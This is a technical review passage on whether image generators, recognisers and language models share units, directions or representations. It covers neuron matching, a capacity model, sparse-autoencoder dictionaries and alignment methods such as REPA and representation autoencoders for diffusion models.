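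The most striking selective unit in the study is in a language model, Pythia-6.9B. The researchers ranked code samples in six programming languages by how strongly they activated one matched unit, then took as much text from the top of the list as there was JavaScript in the collection. This recovered the JavaScript almost perfectly, with an F1 score of 0.98. F1 combines the share of the target found with the share of selections that are correct, so the unit meets both of Gale and colleagues' conditions for a detector. An unmatched unit that also seemed to respond to JavaScript scored 0.09, barely better than the 0.06 for random selection. The test covers only one matched and one unmatched unit, each chosen as the strongest candidate, and programming languages are more clearly defined categories than most things in pictures.

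### A model of competition for clean units

Dravid and colleagues explain the power law with a mathematical model in which features compete for a limited supply of clean units. They rank features by importance, meaning how much the network gains from having each one clearly available, and assume that importance falls as a power of the rank *r*:

$$w_r = C\,r^{-\beta}, \qquad \beta > 1$$

For each feature, *s*ᵣ measures how cleanly its most dedicated unit represents it. It is the variance in the unit's activity that comes from the feature, divided by the variance from everything else, including noise. A value of 0 means that no single unit isolates the feature, although the network may still store it across many units in superposition. The network chooses these values to maximise its total benefit within a budget:

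$$\text{benefit} = w_1\log(1+s_1) + w_2\log(1+s_2) + \cdots, \qquad s_1 + s_2 + \cdots \le \kappa N$$

Because of the logarithm, increasing *s* has diminishing returns. If the feature and the noise are both normally distributed, reading the unit leaves a fraction 1/(1 + *s*) of the uncertainty about the feature. Raising *s* from 0 to 1 removes half of the uncertainty, while raising it from 9 to 10 removes less than one more percentage point. The model limits the total variance of the activations to a fixed average amount per unit, so the budget grows in proportion to *N*. The parameter *κ* sets that amount relative to the noise.

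At the best allocation, a little more cleanness must bring the same benefit for every feature that gets any. The marginal benefit is *w*ᵣ/(1 + *s*ᵣ), and setting it to a constant gives

$$s_r = \left(\frac{r_0}{r}\right)^{\beta} - 1 \quad \text{for } r < r_0, \qquad s_r = 0 \quad \text{otherwise.}$$

The cutoff *r*₀ is the rank beyond which features get no clean unit. Setting the sum of all *s*ᵣ equal to the budget shows that *r*₀ grows as *N*^(1/*β*). If two networks share a unit whenever *s*ᵣ exceeds a threshold *τ*, the number of shared units is *r*₀(1 + *τ*)^(−1/*β*), which also grows as *N*^(1/*β*). An observed exponent of 0.6 corresponds to a *β* of about 1.67.

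The numbers are simplest for *β* = 2 and *κ* = 1. Treating rank as continuous, the budget condition becomes *N* = (*r*₀ − 1)², so *r*₀ is 101 for 10,000 units and 201 for 40,000:

| Rank of the feature | *s* with 10,000 units | *s* with 40,000 units |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 101 | 403 |
| 60 | 1.8 | 10.2 |
| 150 | 0 | 0.8 |

With a threshold of 3, the smaller network has about 50 shared units, and the larger one, with four times as many units in total, has about 100. In the larger network, the feature at rank 10, which was already clean, becomes cleaner, the one at rank 60 crosses the threshold, and the one at rank 150 gets a partly dedicated unit for the first time. The model therefore predicts polarization too, because as the network grows, the average *s* of shared features rises, while the remaining features increase in number and each gets less.

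Cleanness also determines how well two units should correlate. If one network represents a feature with cleanness *s* and the other with *s′*, and the interference in the two units is unrelated, then

$$\text{correlation} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{(1+1/s)(1+1/s')}}$$

The correlation is 0.5 when both values are 1, and 0.9 when both are 9. If a feature's value is 9 in a generator but only 0.1 in a recogniser, the correlation drops to 0.29. Matching therefore finds features that both networks isolate well, and can miss a feature that is very important in only one of them.

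### How much the model explains

The most consequential assumption is that both networks share approximately the same ranking of features. Dravid and colleagues justify it by saying that the networks are of similar size and learn from comparable data. But a feature's importance in their model can include its relevance to the task, and a generator needs details that a classifier can ignore. The model assumes that the rankings agree and derives how many single units should reveal this agreement. It doesn't explain why networks with such different tasks would rank features similarly, which is a large part of what needs explaining.

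The exponent is not an independent prediction either, because nobody has measured *β* for the features of natural images, and a suitable choice of *β* can match any exponent below 1. A separate estimate of *β*, perhaps from how often different features occur and how useful they are, would allow a much stronger test.

The slow growth also depends on the assumption that a single unit can become as clean as the budget allows. For the most important features, *s* grows in proportion to *N*, so a network with fifteen times the units would represent them about fifteen times as cleanly. If *s* instead had a fixed upper limit, because no unit's activity can vary without bound, the optimal allocation would spread the growing budget over more features. The number of features would then rise in proportion to *N*, and the share of matched units would stay constant. If the original model is right, the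 correlations of the best-matched pairs should keep approaching 1 as networks grow.

Dravid and colleagues tested the theory on pairs of simulated networks with 1,024 to 131,072 units. Both networks in a pair had the same features but separate random interference. They set the cleanness of each feature to the value from the theory, then ran the usual matching procedure. For six values of *β* between 1.5 and 3, the number of matches grew with almost exactly the predicted exponent. This helps connect the theory, which counts features above a threshold, to the matching procedure, which keeps mutual best matches of any strength. It cannot show that training produces this allocation of cleanness across features, because the simulation started with it.

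A further implication is that larger networks should share rarer features, and there is some evidence for this in language models. The matched units in larger Pythia models responded more often to specialised text such as code and mathematics, relative to its share of the test data. Greater exposure to such text is an unlikely cause, because all the Pythia models learned from the same mixture and amount of text.

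### DINOv3 and the missing ablation

The DINOv3 family of recognisers does not follow the trend. When Dravid and colleagues matched DINOv3 with the diffusion models, the number of matches did not rise steadily with size or form a clear power law, whereas DINOv2 followed the usual pattern. DINOv3 adds a constraint to DINOv2's training that keeps intermediate representations similar to those from earlier in training. The researchers suspect that this constraint changes how features are arranged among units, but they have not tested this by training the same network with and without it.

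The exception, DINOv3, is a capable encoder, and the success of Zaigrajew and colleagues' labels suggests that its units still respond to things people can name. The growth in matches therefore depends on how a network learns, not just on training a large network on images. The exception is also a problem for the capacity model, in which the training method matters only through its effect on *β* and *κ*. Changing either would alter the slope or height of the curve, but the count would still rise steadily.

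The causal evidence is even more limited. Dravid and colleagues removed matched units from only one network, the language model Pythia-160M. They set 2,672 units with matches in GPT-2 to zero, out of 36,864 in total, and measured how well the model still predicted text. Performance fell sharply, and by much more than when they removed the same number of unmatched units from the same layers. However, they did not choose unmatched units that were equally active, so some of the extra damage could come from removing more strongly active units, whatever they represent.

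The study includes no comparable experiment on an image generator or recogniser, although the technique exists. *Few Channels Draw The Whole Picture* (2026) set selected channels to zero at every layer and step of five diffusion models, including FLUX.2-klein, and measured the effect on image quality and on how well the images fitted their prompts. It selected channels by the size of their activations, and they had no known partners in a recogniser. Setting matched units to zero in the same way would show whether a one-step generator depends on them more than on its other units, and whether removing the units matched to a dog's nose removes the nose from the image.

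## Shared directions and dictionaries instead of single units

Only a small share of the units in a large network have a match in another network. The rest may store different things, or the same things in a different arrangement. A search for matching units can't distinguish between these cases.

### Rotating a layer by 45 degrees

Suppose that network A has one unit for the amount of tree at a position, *t*, and another for the amount of sky, *s*. Network B stores the same amounts turned by 45 degrees:

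$$b_1 = \frac{t+s}{\sqrt2}, \qquad b_2 = \frac{t-s}{\sqrt2}$$

| What is at the position | A: tree unit, sky unit | B: unit 1, unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Dense foliage | 4, 0 | 2.8, 2.8 |
| Open sky | 0, 4 | 2.8, −2.8 |
| Branches against the sky | 2, 2 | 2.8, 0 |

B's first unit has the same value in all three cases, but the amount of tree can still be computed from both units as (*b*₁ + *b*₂)/√2. A next layer with suitably changed weights would therefore produce exactly the same output as in A. A weighted sum of units like this one is called a direction, because its weights form a vector in a space with one axis per unit. Both networks have a direction for trees, but it lies along a single unit's axis only in A.

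With only two units, the best correlation with the tree unit is still about 0.71, which might be high enough to count as a match. The best correlation is much lower in larger layers. After a random rotation of 256 units that vary independently and by equal amounts, the best match for any original unit would typically correlate with it at only about 0.2.

One reason to expect features to line up with units anyway is that many networks replace negative values with zero in each unit separately. In B, this would turn −2.8 into 0, and the distinction between open sky and branches would be lost. Rotation can therefore lose information in such a network, although this alone does not guarantee that the preferred axes will correspond to things like trees and sky.

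### Evidence that units are special

Earlier work had concluded that single units are no more interpretable than random combinations of units. Bau and colleagues tested this in 2017 on the 256 units in the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained on scenes. They applied a random rotation to the layer and dissected the 256 resulting directions as if they were units. The number of different concepts that matched at least one direction fell by 80%. They also tried partial rotations, and the number fell further as the rotation increased.

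The rotated layer holds the same information, and a network that undoes the rotation in its next step classifies every picture as before. Good classification therefore does not guarantee interpretable units. Zhou and colleagues repeated the test on a second network and again found a significant drop in interpretable units.

The test compares units with random directions, so a carefully chosen direction could still beat both. It is also run on one network at a time, and two networks could each have a special set of axes without having the same one.

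### Evidence that networks choose different units

*Convergent Learning* addressed that last possibility under conditions that favour agreement. Yixuan Li and colleagues trained four networks of the same AlexNet-based design on the same ImageNet photographs, varying only the random starting weights. The networks' accuracies were all within 0.2 percentage points of each other. For each unit, the researchers then looked for the most correlated unit in the same layer of another network.

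| Convolutional layer | Units with no partner above a correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 17% |
| 2 | 37% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 4 | 92% |
| 5 | 75% |

Most units in the later layers thus had no close counterpart even in a nearly identical network. Opposite tasks therefore cannot be the only reason for the low match rates between generators and recognisers.

Li and colleagues next trained a linear map to predict each unit in one network from several units in another, with a penalty that pushed most weights to zero. On average, 4.7 units were enough to predict a unit with little loss of accuracy in the first layer, and 2.5 in the second. They concluded that the networks share small subspaces, each spanned by a few units, but not always the individual units within them. For example, one network might use six units for faces where another uses five, so one of the six would have no counterpart.

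The evidence for shared subspaces comes from those two layers. In the fifth layer, the map's error was 0.484 with no penalty and 0.477 with the strongest penalty, so access to many units made little difference. Either the networks differ there or the training of the map failed, and the researchers could not tell which.

### Combinations that recognise a concept

Fong and Vedaldi (2018), in *Net2Vec*, compared the best unit for a concept with the best combination of units. For each of 682 concepts with outlined regions, they learned a weight *w*ₖ for every unit *k* in a layer and predicted the concept's region from

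$$M(p) = \sigma\Big(\sum_k w_k \,\mathbf{1}[a_k(p) > T_k]\Big).$$

Each unit that exceeds its threshold *T*ₖ at position *p* adds its weight to the sum, and *σ* maps the sum to a value between 0 and 1. *T*ₖ is the 0.5% threshold from the original dissection method. A single unit is the special case in which all weights but one are zero.

On held-out pictures, combinations of units did better than single units on average, and up to four times as well for some colours. In AlexNet's last convolutional layer, the overlap with the outlined regions was best with about 8 units for parts and materials, 16 for objects and 128 for colours. Adding more units then reduced the overlap for parts and materials, so the advantage of combinations does not come only from having more weights to adjust. Fong and Vedaldi also found that many units contribute to several concepts.

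These results are compatible with the rotation test. A network's units match human concepts much better than random directions do, but worse than directions fitted to those concepts. But the fitting uses human labels, and it will find any combination of units that predicts the label, whether or not the rest of the network uses that combination.

Generators have such directions too. Xu and Zheng (2021), in *Linear Semantics in Generative Adversarial Networks*, enlarged the activation maps of every layer except the output to the size of the finished picture. Each pixel then had one long list of activations, and a linear map turned that list into a score for each category, such as hair, nose or background:

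$$S = \sum_{i} \mathrm{up}(T_i\, x_i)$$

Here *x*ᵢ holds the feature maps of layer *i*, *T*ᵢ is a learned matrix and "up" stands for the enlargement. Every category has its own direction, and each pixel gets the label with the highest score. They trained the map on 51,200 generated pictures that a segmentation network had labelled and tested it on another 10,000.

If a generator stored its categories in a form that was hard to read linearly, a nonlinear map should do much better than a linear one. Xu and Zheng built two nonlinear maps, and the linear map scored within 3.5% of them for most generators and within 8% for StyleGAN on bedrooms and churches. The linear map also needed very few examples, reaching 88.1% of its fully trained score with 16 labelled faces. *Extracting Semantic Knowledge from GANs with Unsupervised Learning* (2022) tested the related question of whether a linear boundary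 can separate one category from everything else, and concluded that it generally can in GANs.

The map reads all layers at once, so its overall score does not show how deep in the generator a direction for hair exists. Some of the score may come from the layers closest to the output, because they hold something near the finished pixels and hair is partly recognisable by colour and texture.

Fong and Vedaldi's recogniser and Xu and Zheng's generators therefore both have directions for object parts. But as with dissected units, this shows only that the labels match. Testing whether the directions respond alike requires running both models on the same pictures and deriving the directions from the activations instead of from a list of human categories.

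### One dictionary for three recognisers

Sparse autoencoders find directions without such a list. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (Olson, Hinck and colleagues, 2025) compared the features these autoencoders learn with the original coordinates of DINOv2. ImageNet's categories belong to a tree of broader groups, such as whales or woodwind instruments. For each feature, Olson and colleagues found the smallest group containing every category that activated it, then calculated what share of the categories in that group activated it. The share exceeded 99% for 479 of 491,520 learned features, 6 of 491,520 random directions, and none of DINOv2's 61,440 original coordinates.

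That is only one learned feature in a thousand, though far more than chance. The result also does not carry over directly to the units that matching studies use. Olson and colleagues studied the values passed between transformer layers, whereas Dravid and colleagues studied neurons inside the feed-forward part, where an activation function acts on each neuron separately. No such function acts on the values passed between layers, so there is less reason to expect their individual coordinates to line up with features.

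A dictionary trained on one model cannot be compared entry by entry with a dictionary trained on another. Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, got around this by training one set of concepts for several models together. Each model *i* has its own encoder, which turns its activations *A*⁽ⁱ⁾ into a list of concept strengths *Z* and keeps only the largest few. Each model *j* also has its own decoder *D*⁽ʲ⁾, which gives that model's direction for every concept:

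$$Z = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W^{(i)}(A^{(i)} - b^{(i)})\big), \qquad \hat A^{(j)} = Z\,D^{(j)}$$

At each training step, the program picks one model at random, encodes its activations for a batch of pictures and reconstructs the activations of all the models from that encoding. The loss is the sum of the reconstruction errors. In the tree example, concept 1 could have the direction (1, 0) in network A and (0.71, 0.71) in network B, so the agreement between the networks would be visible despite the rotation.

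Thasarathan and colleagues trained a dictionary of 6,144 concepts on the final layers of three recognition models: DINOv2, SigLIP, which learns from images paired with text as CLIP does, and a vision transformer that classifies ImageNet photographs.

The dictionary explained some of the variation in each model's activations even when the code came from another model, though less than when it came from the same one. The researchers measured how evenly the three models shared each concept by counting how often it was active in each, then scoring the evenness of the counts from 0 to 1. More than 1,000 concepts were at the top of the scale. A second cluster lay around 0.6, close to the 0.63 that a concept gets if two models use it equally and the third never does. DINOv2 had concepts of its own for converging perspective lines, tilted views and the top faces of boxes.

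A concept that is active equally often in each model scores 1, even if it is active for dogs in one model and for cars in another. A stricter measure is how often a concept is active in all three models at the same position in the same picture. For roughly the 100 most important concepts, this happened 50% to 80% of the time. The average was lower, at 27% of activations for DINOv2, 34% for SigLIP and 33% for the classifier.

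The researchers also report that the most important concepts are the most widely shared, based on a correlation of 0.63 between a concept's importance and the number of times it was active in all three models at once. Part of this correlation comes from how they measured importance. They used a concept's average strength and the size of its direction, so a concept that is rarely active will usually have both low importance and few shared activations.

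Joint training may also create some of the agreement, since it favors concepts that help to reconstruct every model. Thasarathan and colleagues therefore trained an ordinary sparse autoencoder on each model and looked for the joint concepts there. They counted two directions as a match if their cosine similarity was above 0.5. The classifier's own dictionary had matches for 38% of the joint concepts, DINOv2's for 26% and SigLIP's for 23%. Random directions had no matches. The most widely shared concepts were more likely to have a match.

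Thasarathan and colleagues conclude that joint training finds concepts that separate training misses. But the same numbers would result if the joint loss had shifted many directions towards a compromise between the models. A useful baseline would be the overlap between two ordinary dictionaries trained on the same model from different initializations, because that is the most agreement to expect.

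### What recurs across 162 models

Training a joint dictionary on a hundred models would take a lot of computation. Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, avoided this by describing each model with a table of similarities between photographs. They ran 162 models on the same 22,248 photographs of objects, 12 for each of 1,854 categories, and recorded the activations in the layer before the output. For each model, they then calculated the similarity of every pair of photographs from the distance between their activations. Rotating a layer's activations doesn't change these distances, so networks A and B would get identical tables.

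They split each table *S* into 50 dimensions by finding a matrix *W* with no negative entries that minimises

$$\tfrac12\,\lVert S - WW^{\mathsf T}\rVert_F^2 .$$

Each column of *W* is one dimension and gives every photograph a weight, so a dimension might have high weights for all the animals and zeros elsewhere. The entries of *W* cannot be negative, so the dimensions can only add to one another, and according to Mahner and colleagues this determines everything about them except their order. If negative entries were allowed, any rotation of *W* would fit equally well and the dimensions would be arbitrary.

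To score how universal a dimension is, the researchers paired the 50 dimensions of one model one to one with the 50 of another to maximize total agreement, measured by the squared cosine between the paired dimensions' columns of weights. A dimension's score is its average agreement over the other 161 models, corrected for the agreement that remains when the researchers shuffle the photographs. A score of 0 means chance-level agreement, and 1 means perfect recurrence.

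The universality scores of the 8,100 dimensions ranged from almost 0 to 0.54. Repeated runs on a single model agree at a median of only 0.84, so the most universal dimension reached 64% of the realistic maximum. Most models had some dimensions that recurred widely across models and some that were largely specific to one model.

People then judged what the 64 highest-weighted photographs had in common for each of 1,059 dimensions. They found no common theme in 78% of the least universal dimensions, compared with 4% of the most universal. About 80% of the most universal dimensions grouped objects by meaning, for example as animals or food, whether or not they looked alike. The model-specific dimensions that people could make sense of tended to be about colour or texture.

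This differs from the results of matching units, where *Rosetta Neurons* found shared units for contours, shading and the colour red. The choice of layer and pictures probably explains much of the difference. A recogniser's activations are closest to its answer in the layer before the output, and photographs of single objects vary mainly in which object they contain. In earlier layers, Mahner and colleagues found that universal dimensions were still easier to interpret, but fewer of them were about meaning. The ranking of models was fairly similar on photographs of cluttered scenes, with a correlation of 0.81.

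The study's results also conflict with those of Thasarathan and colleagues on how universality relates to importance. Removing a universal dimension damaged the reconstruction of a model's similarity table no more than removing a model-specific one did, and the correlation between universality and importance was close to zero. The two studies define importance differently, but the newer result is a reason not to assume that the shared part of a network is the main part.

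#### Monkeys and people

Mahner and colleagues suspected that universal dimensions reflect the visual world more than the design of any model, in which case animals that see the same world should have them too. They used each model's dimensions to predict recordings from the inferior temporal cortex of two macaques, a brain area involved in recognising objects. Models with more universal dimensions predicted the recordings better, with a correlation of 0.74 between universality and prediction accuracy across models. Within a model, the more universal half of the dimensions predicted the recordings better than the other half.

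The comparison with people used a test in which a participant sees three photographs and picks the odd one out. The universal half of a model's dimensions predicted the choice 42% of the time and the other half 37%, compared with 33% for guessing. The difference is reliable, but even the universal half failed to predict most choices. Across models, the correlation between universality and accuracy on this test was 0.76.

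Both tests used photographs from the same collection of objects, so dimensions that sort objects into sensible groups have an advantage in both. The relationships remained after controlling for how closely a model's dimensions follow the object categories.

#### The missing generators

The 162 models include no GANs or diffusion models. The closest are the Taskonomy encoders, which share a design and training images but were trained on different tasks, including copying an image, filling in missing parts and removing noise. These encoders generally had low universality, with group averages between 0.05 and 0.12, compared with a median of 0.22 for the full set. Among them, the encoder trained to classify objects scored highest and the one trained to remove noise scored lowest.

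Diffusion models also learn to remove noise, so this is a hint, though a weak one, that a generator's dimensions might recur less in other models. Mahner and colleagues attribute the whole group's low scores to narrow training, whereas a large diffusion model learns from far more varied pictures and has to handle every level of noise.

### Dictionaries inside diffusion models

Researchers have trained many sparse autoencoders on diffusion models, but these models generate an image over many steps, which makes it hard to say what counts as one feature. Tinaz and colleagues trained separate dictionaries for different blocks and steps, so a feature at the start of generation has no fixed counterpart at the end. *SAeUron* used one dictionary for all steps, but only in one block.

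*SharedSAE* (Lei and Yao, 2026) trains a single dictionary across four blocks and all 50 steps of Stable Diffusion XL. This model removes noise with a U-Net, which shrinks its activation maps and then enlarges them. SharedSAE takes each block's contribution (its output minus its input) and divides it by its typical size. A small adapter for each block and an offset for each step then bring these contributions into a common form, and one encoder represents them using 20 of 10,240 features.

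The dictionary explains about 60% of the variance in the blocks' contributions. Lei and Yao compare this with 51% for four separate dictionaries from earlier work. Those dictionaries were made for and tested on a version of the model that generates in one step, so the two percentages describe different activations.

A common dictionary let Lei and Yao follow a concept through the generation process. In one block on the shrinking side, they compared the five features that best represented a concept at each step with the five from the first step. The average overlap fell from 0.746 to 0.485 over the course of generation, and the other three blocks showed the same downward trend. The shrinking-side block's share of activity also generally fell, while the shares of the middle block and one block on the enlarging side rose. For trains, benches, horses and airplanes, some features on the shrinking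 side were active early and faded as others on the enlarging side became more active.

One feature in the middle block was active along the bodies of cats, dogs and horses, and 10 to 100 times weaker for the other concepts tested. Suppressing the features for a horse sometimes made the model draw something else, such as a person, in the horse's place with a similar outline. This fits the earlier finding by Tinaz and colleagues that the layout forms near the start of generation.

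The dictionary's loss penalises differences between the blocks' average use of features, so some of the sharing found between blocks results from this penalty. The features that Lei and Yao pick for a concept also vary with the starting noise. With the same prompts but different noise, about seven of the ten selected features stayed the same, compared with eight or nine for the one-step dictionaries.

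When comparing a generator with a recogniser, how features move across blocks and steps matters more than the exact numbers. A recogniser's horse unit might correspond to one feature of the generator at step 5 and to another, in a different block, at step 45. A study that records only one block at one step could miss either match.

### No dictionary for both kinds of model

No published dictionary appears to cover the internal activations of both an image generator and an image recogniser. Several studies come close:

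- The dictionary that Bohacek and colleagues used to study four generators belongs to DINOv2 and covers only the finished pictures.
- Olson and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on DINOv2 and on Stable Diffusion, but separately, and the one for Stable Diffusion covers its text encoder and not the part that draws.
- *Uncovering Understanding-Generation Synergy in Native Unified Multimodal Models* (2026) compares models trained to interpret images, to generate them or to do both, and projects their activations onto three common directions. These serve to colour pictures for visual inspection, and three directions are far too few to list what the models share.

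The method of Thasarathan and colleagues would need little change to include a generator, since its loss only requires activations from each model for the same pictures. A researcher could collect these from a one-step generator as the matching studies did. Many-step diffusion models can also take photographs, because a photograph with added noise is the kind of input they were trained on. The researcher would still have to choose which steps and blocks to use, or let the dictionary cover all of them, as Lei and Yao did.

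A joint dictionary would also need a control for similarities between networks that don't depend on learning. A generator's late layers and a recogniser's early layers both stay close to the pixels, so the dictionary would find shared colours and edges in almost any pair. Adding the raw pixels of each patch as another "model" would help to separate these similarities from learned features. If a concept for dogs' noses could be read from both networks but not from the pixels, the networks would share a learned feature, even if neither had a single unit for it.

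## Comparing and exchanging whole representations

Researchers can also study a generator and a recogniser together without looking for shared units or directions. They check whether pictures with similar activations across a whole layer of one network also have similar activations in a layer of the other, or they use one network to train or improve the other. This work covers some of the largest and newest models, but it reveals less about how each network organises the information it stores.

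### Scoring two layers by their neighbours

In a whole-layer comparison, both networks process the same set of pictures. The researcher calculates the distance between every pair of pictures in each network, as Mahner and colleagues did for their similarity tables, then compares the two sets of distances. This method doesn't compare individual units, so the layers can differ in size.

A common score is the mutual nearest-neighbour overlap. For each picture *i*, it takes the *k* closest pictures in network A and the *k* closest in network B, and counts how many appear in both sets. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, write it for *m* pictures as

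$$s = \frac{1}{mk}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\big|\,\mathcal N_k^A(i)\cap \mathcal N_k^B(i)\,\big|.$$

Suppose that there are five pictures, and that these are the two nearest neighbours of each, closest first:

| Picture | In the generator | In the recogniser | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oak | pine, church | pine, dog | 1 |
| Pine | oak, church | oak, dog | 1 |
| Church | chapel, pine | chapel, dog | 1 |
| Chapel | church, dog | church, dog | 2 |
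| Dog | chapel, church | pine, oak | 0 |

With *k* = 1, the networks share four of the five closest neighbours, for a score of 0.8, whereas random choices would average 0.25. With *k* = 2, they share five of ten neighbours, for a score of 0.5. Random choices would also average 0.5, because each set of two neighbours comes from only four candidates. The same two layers can therefore match well on the closest neighbour but no better than chance on the two closest.

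Other scores use all the distances at once. The best known is centred kernel alignment (CKA), which measures how well the two networks' full tables of similarities match.

In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) showed that making a network deeper or wider can by itself raise these scores. They corrected for this using scores for randomly paired inputs. When they compared networks for different kinds of data, such as images and text, agreement on close neighbours remained after the correction, but the apparent convergence on global measures largely disappeared. Shi and colleagues argue that it may have disappeared because of how the correction handles the best score over many pairs of layers, so they consider it an open question whether the networks converge globally. They also point out that adding pictures while keeping *k* fixed makes the neighbour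 test stricter, so scores from different studies are hard to compare.

Two layers can get a high score without sharing any units. Networks A and B from the previous section, which differ only by a rotation, would score a perfect 1. Layers that do share units can also score low. Suppose that two layers have 1,000 equally variable, independent units each, of which 50 are the same in both and the rest are unrelated. The shared units contribute only 5% of the squared distance between two pictures, so the two sets of squared distances would correlate at about 0.05.

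### How close diffusion models come by themselves

In *Representation Alignment for Generation*, Yu, Kwak and colleagues (2024) measured how similar diffusion transformers become to the recogniser DINOv2 without being trained to match it. Their main example was SiT-XL, a 28-layer model with 675 million parameters, trained on ImageNet for 7 million steps. They compared the networks on 10,000 ImageNet photographs using CKNNA, a version of CKA that counts a pair of photographs only if one is among the other's ten nearest neighbours in both networks.

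SiT, a generator, agreed with DINOv2 more than MAE did, although MAE is a recogniser trained on the same collection of photographs as SiT. MoCo v3, another self-supervised encoder, agreed with DINOv2 more than SiT did. Whether a network generates or recognises images therefore does not determine how similar its layers will be to another network's.

Agreement increased with model size and training length. Some of the increase with size could be the inflation that Gröger and colleagues describe, but this cannot explain the increase during training, when model size is fixed. Even after 7 million steps, SiT was less similar to DINOv2 than MoCo v3 was.

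Yu and colleagues also trained a linear classifier on SiT's activations at each depth. Accuracy peaked at layer 20, where it was still well below DINOv2's, and then dropped quickly. They suggest that the last layers have to move away from the content of the picture to produce its fine detail.

### Pushing a generator towards DINOv2

Yu and colleagues then added this similarity to the training objective. Their method, REPA, gives the generator a noisy image and DINOv2 the clean version. A small trainable network *h* converts the generator's activations at patch *n*, written **g**ₙ, into a prediction of DINOv2's vector **y**ₙ for the same patch. Training minimises

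$$L_{\text{denoise}} \;-\; \lambda\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\cos\big(\mathbf y_n,\; h(\mathbf g_n)\big),$$

where *N* is the number of patches and *λ* is usually 0.5. DINOv2 itself does not change, and the generator no longer needs DINOv2 or *h* after training.

| Generator | Training steps | FID without REPA | FID with REPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| SiT-B, 130 million parameters | 400,000 | 33.0 | 24.4 |
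| SiT-L, 458 million | 400,000 | 18.8 | 9.7 |
| SiT-XL, 675 million | 400,000 | 17.2 | 7.9 |
| SiT-XL | 4 million | – | 5.9 |
| SiT-XL | 7 million | 8.3 | – |

With REPA, SiT-XL did slightly better after 400,000 training steps than the ordinary version did after 7 million, which is 17.5 times as many. This speed-up is measured only in the generator's training steps, so it excludes the compute used to train DINOv2.

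A recogniser's representation can help a generator even when both learned from the same photographs. SiT-L improved from 18.8 to 11.9 when the target was the original DINO, and to 12.5 with MAE, both of which had learned only from ImageNet. DINOv2 learned from 142 million images, so part of its benefit might come from the extra data.

The alignment worked best early in the network. Moving it from layer 8 to layer 16 of SiT-L made the generator more like a recogniser, raising the accuracy of a linear classifier on the aligned features from 68.1% to 71.1%, but it made the generated images worse, raising FID from 10.0 to 12.1.

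### Which part of the recogniser helps

Singh, Leng and colleagues (2025), in *What matters for Representation Alignment*, used 27 encoders as targets and found an absolute correlation of only 0.26 between an encoder's ImageNet accuracy and the generator's FID. This result did not support Yu and colleagues' finding, from a smaller comparison, that encoders with higher classification accuracy made better targets.

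Spatial structure was a much better predictor. It describes how an encoder relates the patches within one picture, for example whether two patches of the same dog are more alike than a patch of dog and a patch of grass. One measure of it is the average cosine similarity between nearby patches minus the average between distant ones. This measure had an absolute correlation of 0.85 with FID across the 27 encoders.

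An encoder can have higher ImageNet accuracy than another and still lead to worse image generation. PE-Core-G has an ImageNet accuracy of 82.8% on its patches but produced an FID of 32.3 after 100,000 steps. PE-Spatial-B, a small related model tuned for spatial tasks, has an accuracy of 53.1% and produced an FID of about 21. In a more controlled test, Singh and colleagues mixed DINOv2's summary of the whole picture into each of its patch vectors. Accuracy rose from 70.7% to 78.5%, while FID worsened from 19.2 to 25.4.

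Even aligning the generator with SIFT and HOG features helped, although these are hand-designed descriptions of local edges and gradients, with no learned units for trees or noses. An improvement from alignment is therefore not, by itself, evidence that the generator has acquired a recogniser's object units.

### Alignment late in training

Whether REPA helps depends on the stage of training. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *REPA Works Until It Doesn't*, switched off the alignment partway through training. Stopping it after 100,000 steps made the final pictures worse than leaving it on, but stopping it after 400,000 made them better.

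To see why, Wang and colleagues compared the directions in which the two parts of the loss would change the weights of SiT-XL's eighth layer. At low noise levels, the directions broadly agreed for the first 200,000 steps, were nearly unrelated by 400,000, and conflicted after that. At medium noise levels, they still agreed. The generator works on texture and fine grain at low noise levels, and Wang and colleagues argue that DINOv2 discards much of this detail. When they gave DINOv2 blurred pictures, the early speed-up was almost the same, so the generator mainly gains coarse structure from alignment.

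The revised method also aligns the attention patterns of the two networks, then stops all alignment after 250,000 steps. It reached an FID of 8.39 in 50 passes through ImageNet, while ordinary SiT-XL reached 8.61 after 1,400 passes.

Pictures can keep improving as training with REPA continues, even if there is a late conflict. The FID of Yu and colleagues' SiT-XL improved from 7.9 to 5.9 between 400,000 and 4 million steps with alignment on throughout. *PixelDiT* (2025) describes a diffusion transformer that works directly on pixels. Its FID was 2.36 with REPA and 6.58 without after 80 passes, and 1.97 and 4.33 after 160, so the advantage of alignment shrank but remained large. Keeping alignment on can thus be worse than stopping it in time but still much better than never using it. Some developers now plan to stop alignment partway through training. *Motif-Video 2B* (2026) describes a video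 generator whose developers used alignment for images and low-resolution video and switched it off for the higher resolutions.

### Generating a recogniser's features

SiT generates a compressed code, which a separately trained autoencoder turns into an image. REPA-E, a successor to REPA, uses the alignment loss to train this autoencoder too. According to the survey *Representation Learning in Diffusion and Flow-based Model* (2026), REPA-E trains 17 times faster than REPA.

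Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Transformers with Representation Autoencoders*, went further and replaced the code with the output of a frozen recogniser, DINOv2. The diffusion model learns to generate DINOv2's patch vectors, and a trained decoder turns them into pixels. This only works if DINOv2 keeps enough detail to redraw a picture, which many researchers had doubted. Photographs rebuilt from its features had a better (lower) FID than those from the standard autoencoder, 0.49 compared with 0.62.

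The standard diffusion recipe failed at first, with an FID of 23.08. Adjusting the noise levels to the much longer vectors lowered the FID to 4.81, and training the decoder on slightly noisy features lowered it to 4.28. With a wider final part of the network, FID reached 2.16 after 80 passes through ImageNet and 1.51 after 800.

Zheng and colleagues also trained the same two networks on raw pixels, with patches that contained as many numbers as DINOv2's vectors. FID was 51.09 for the standard network and 30.56 for the wider one, so the length of the vectors does not explain the success. PixelDiT did far better on pixels, so the gap is probably this large partly because the design was made for DINOv2's features.

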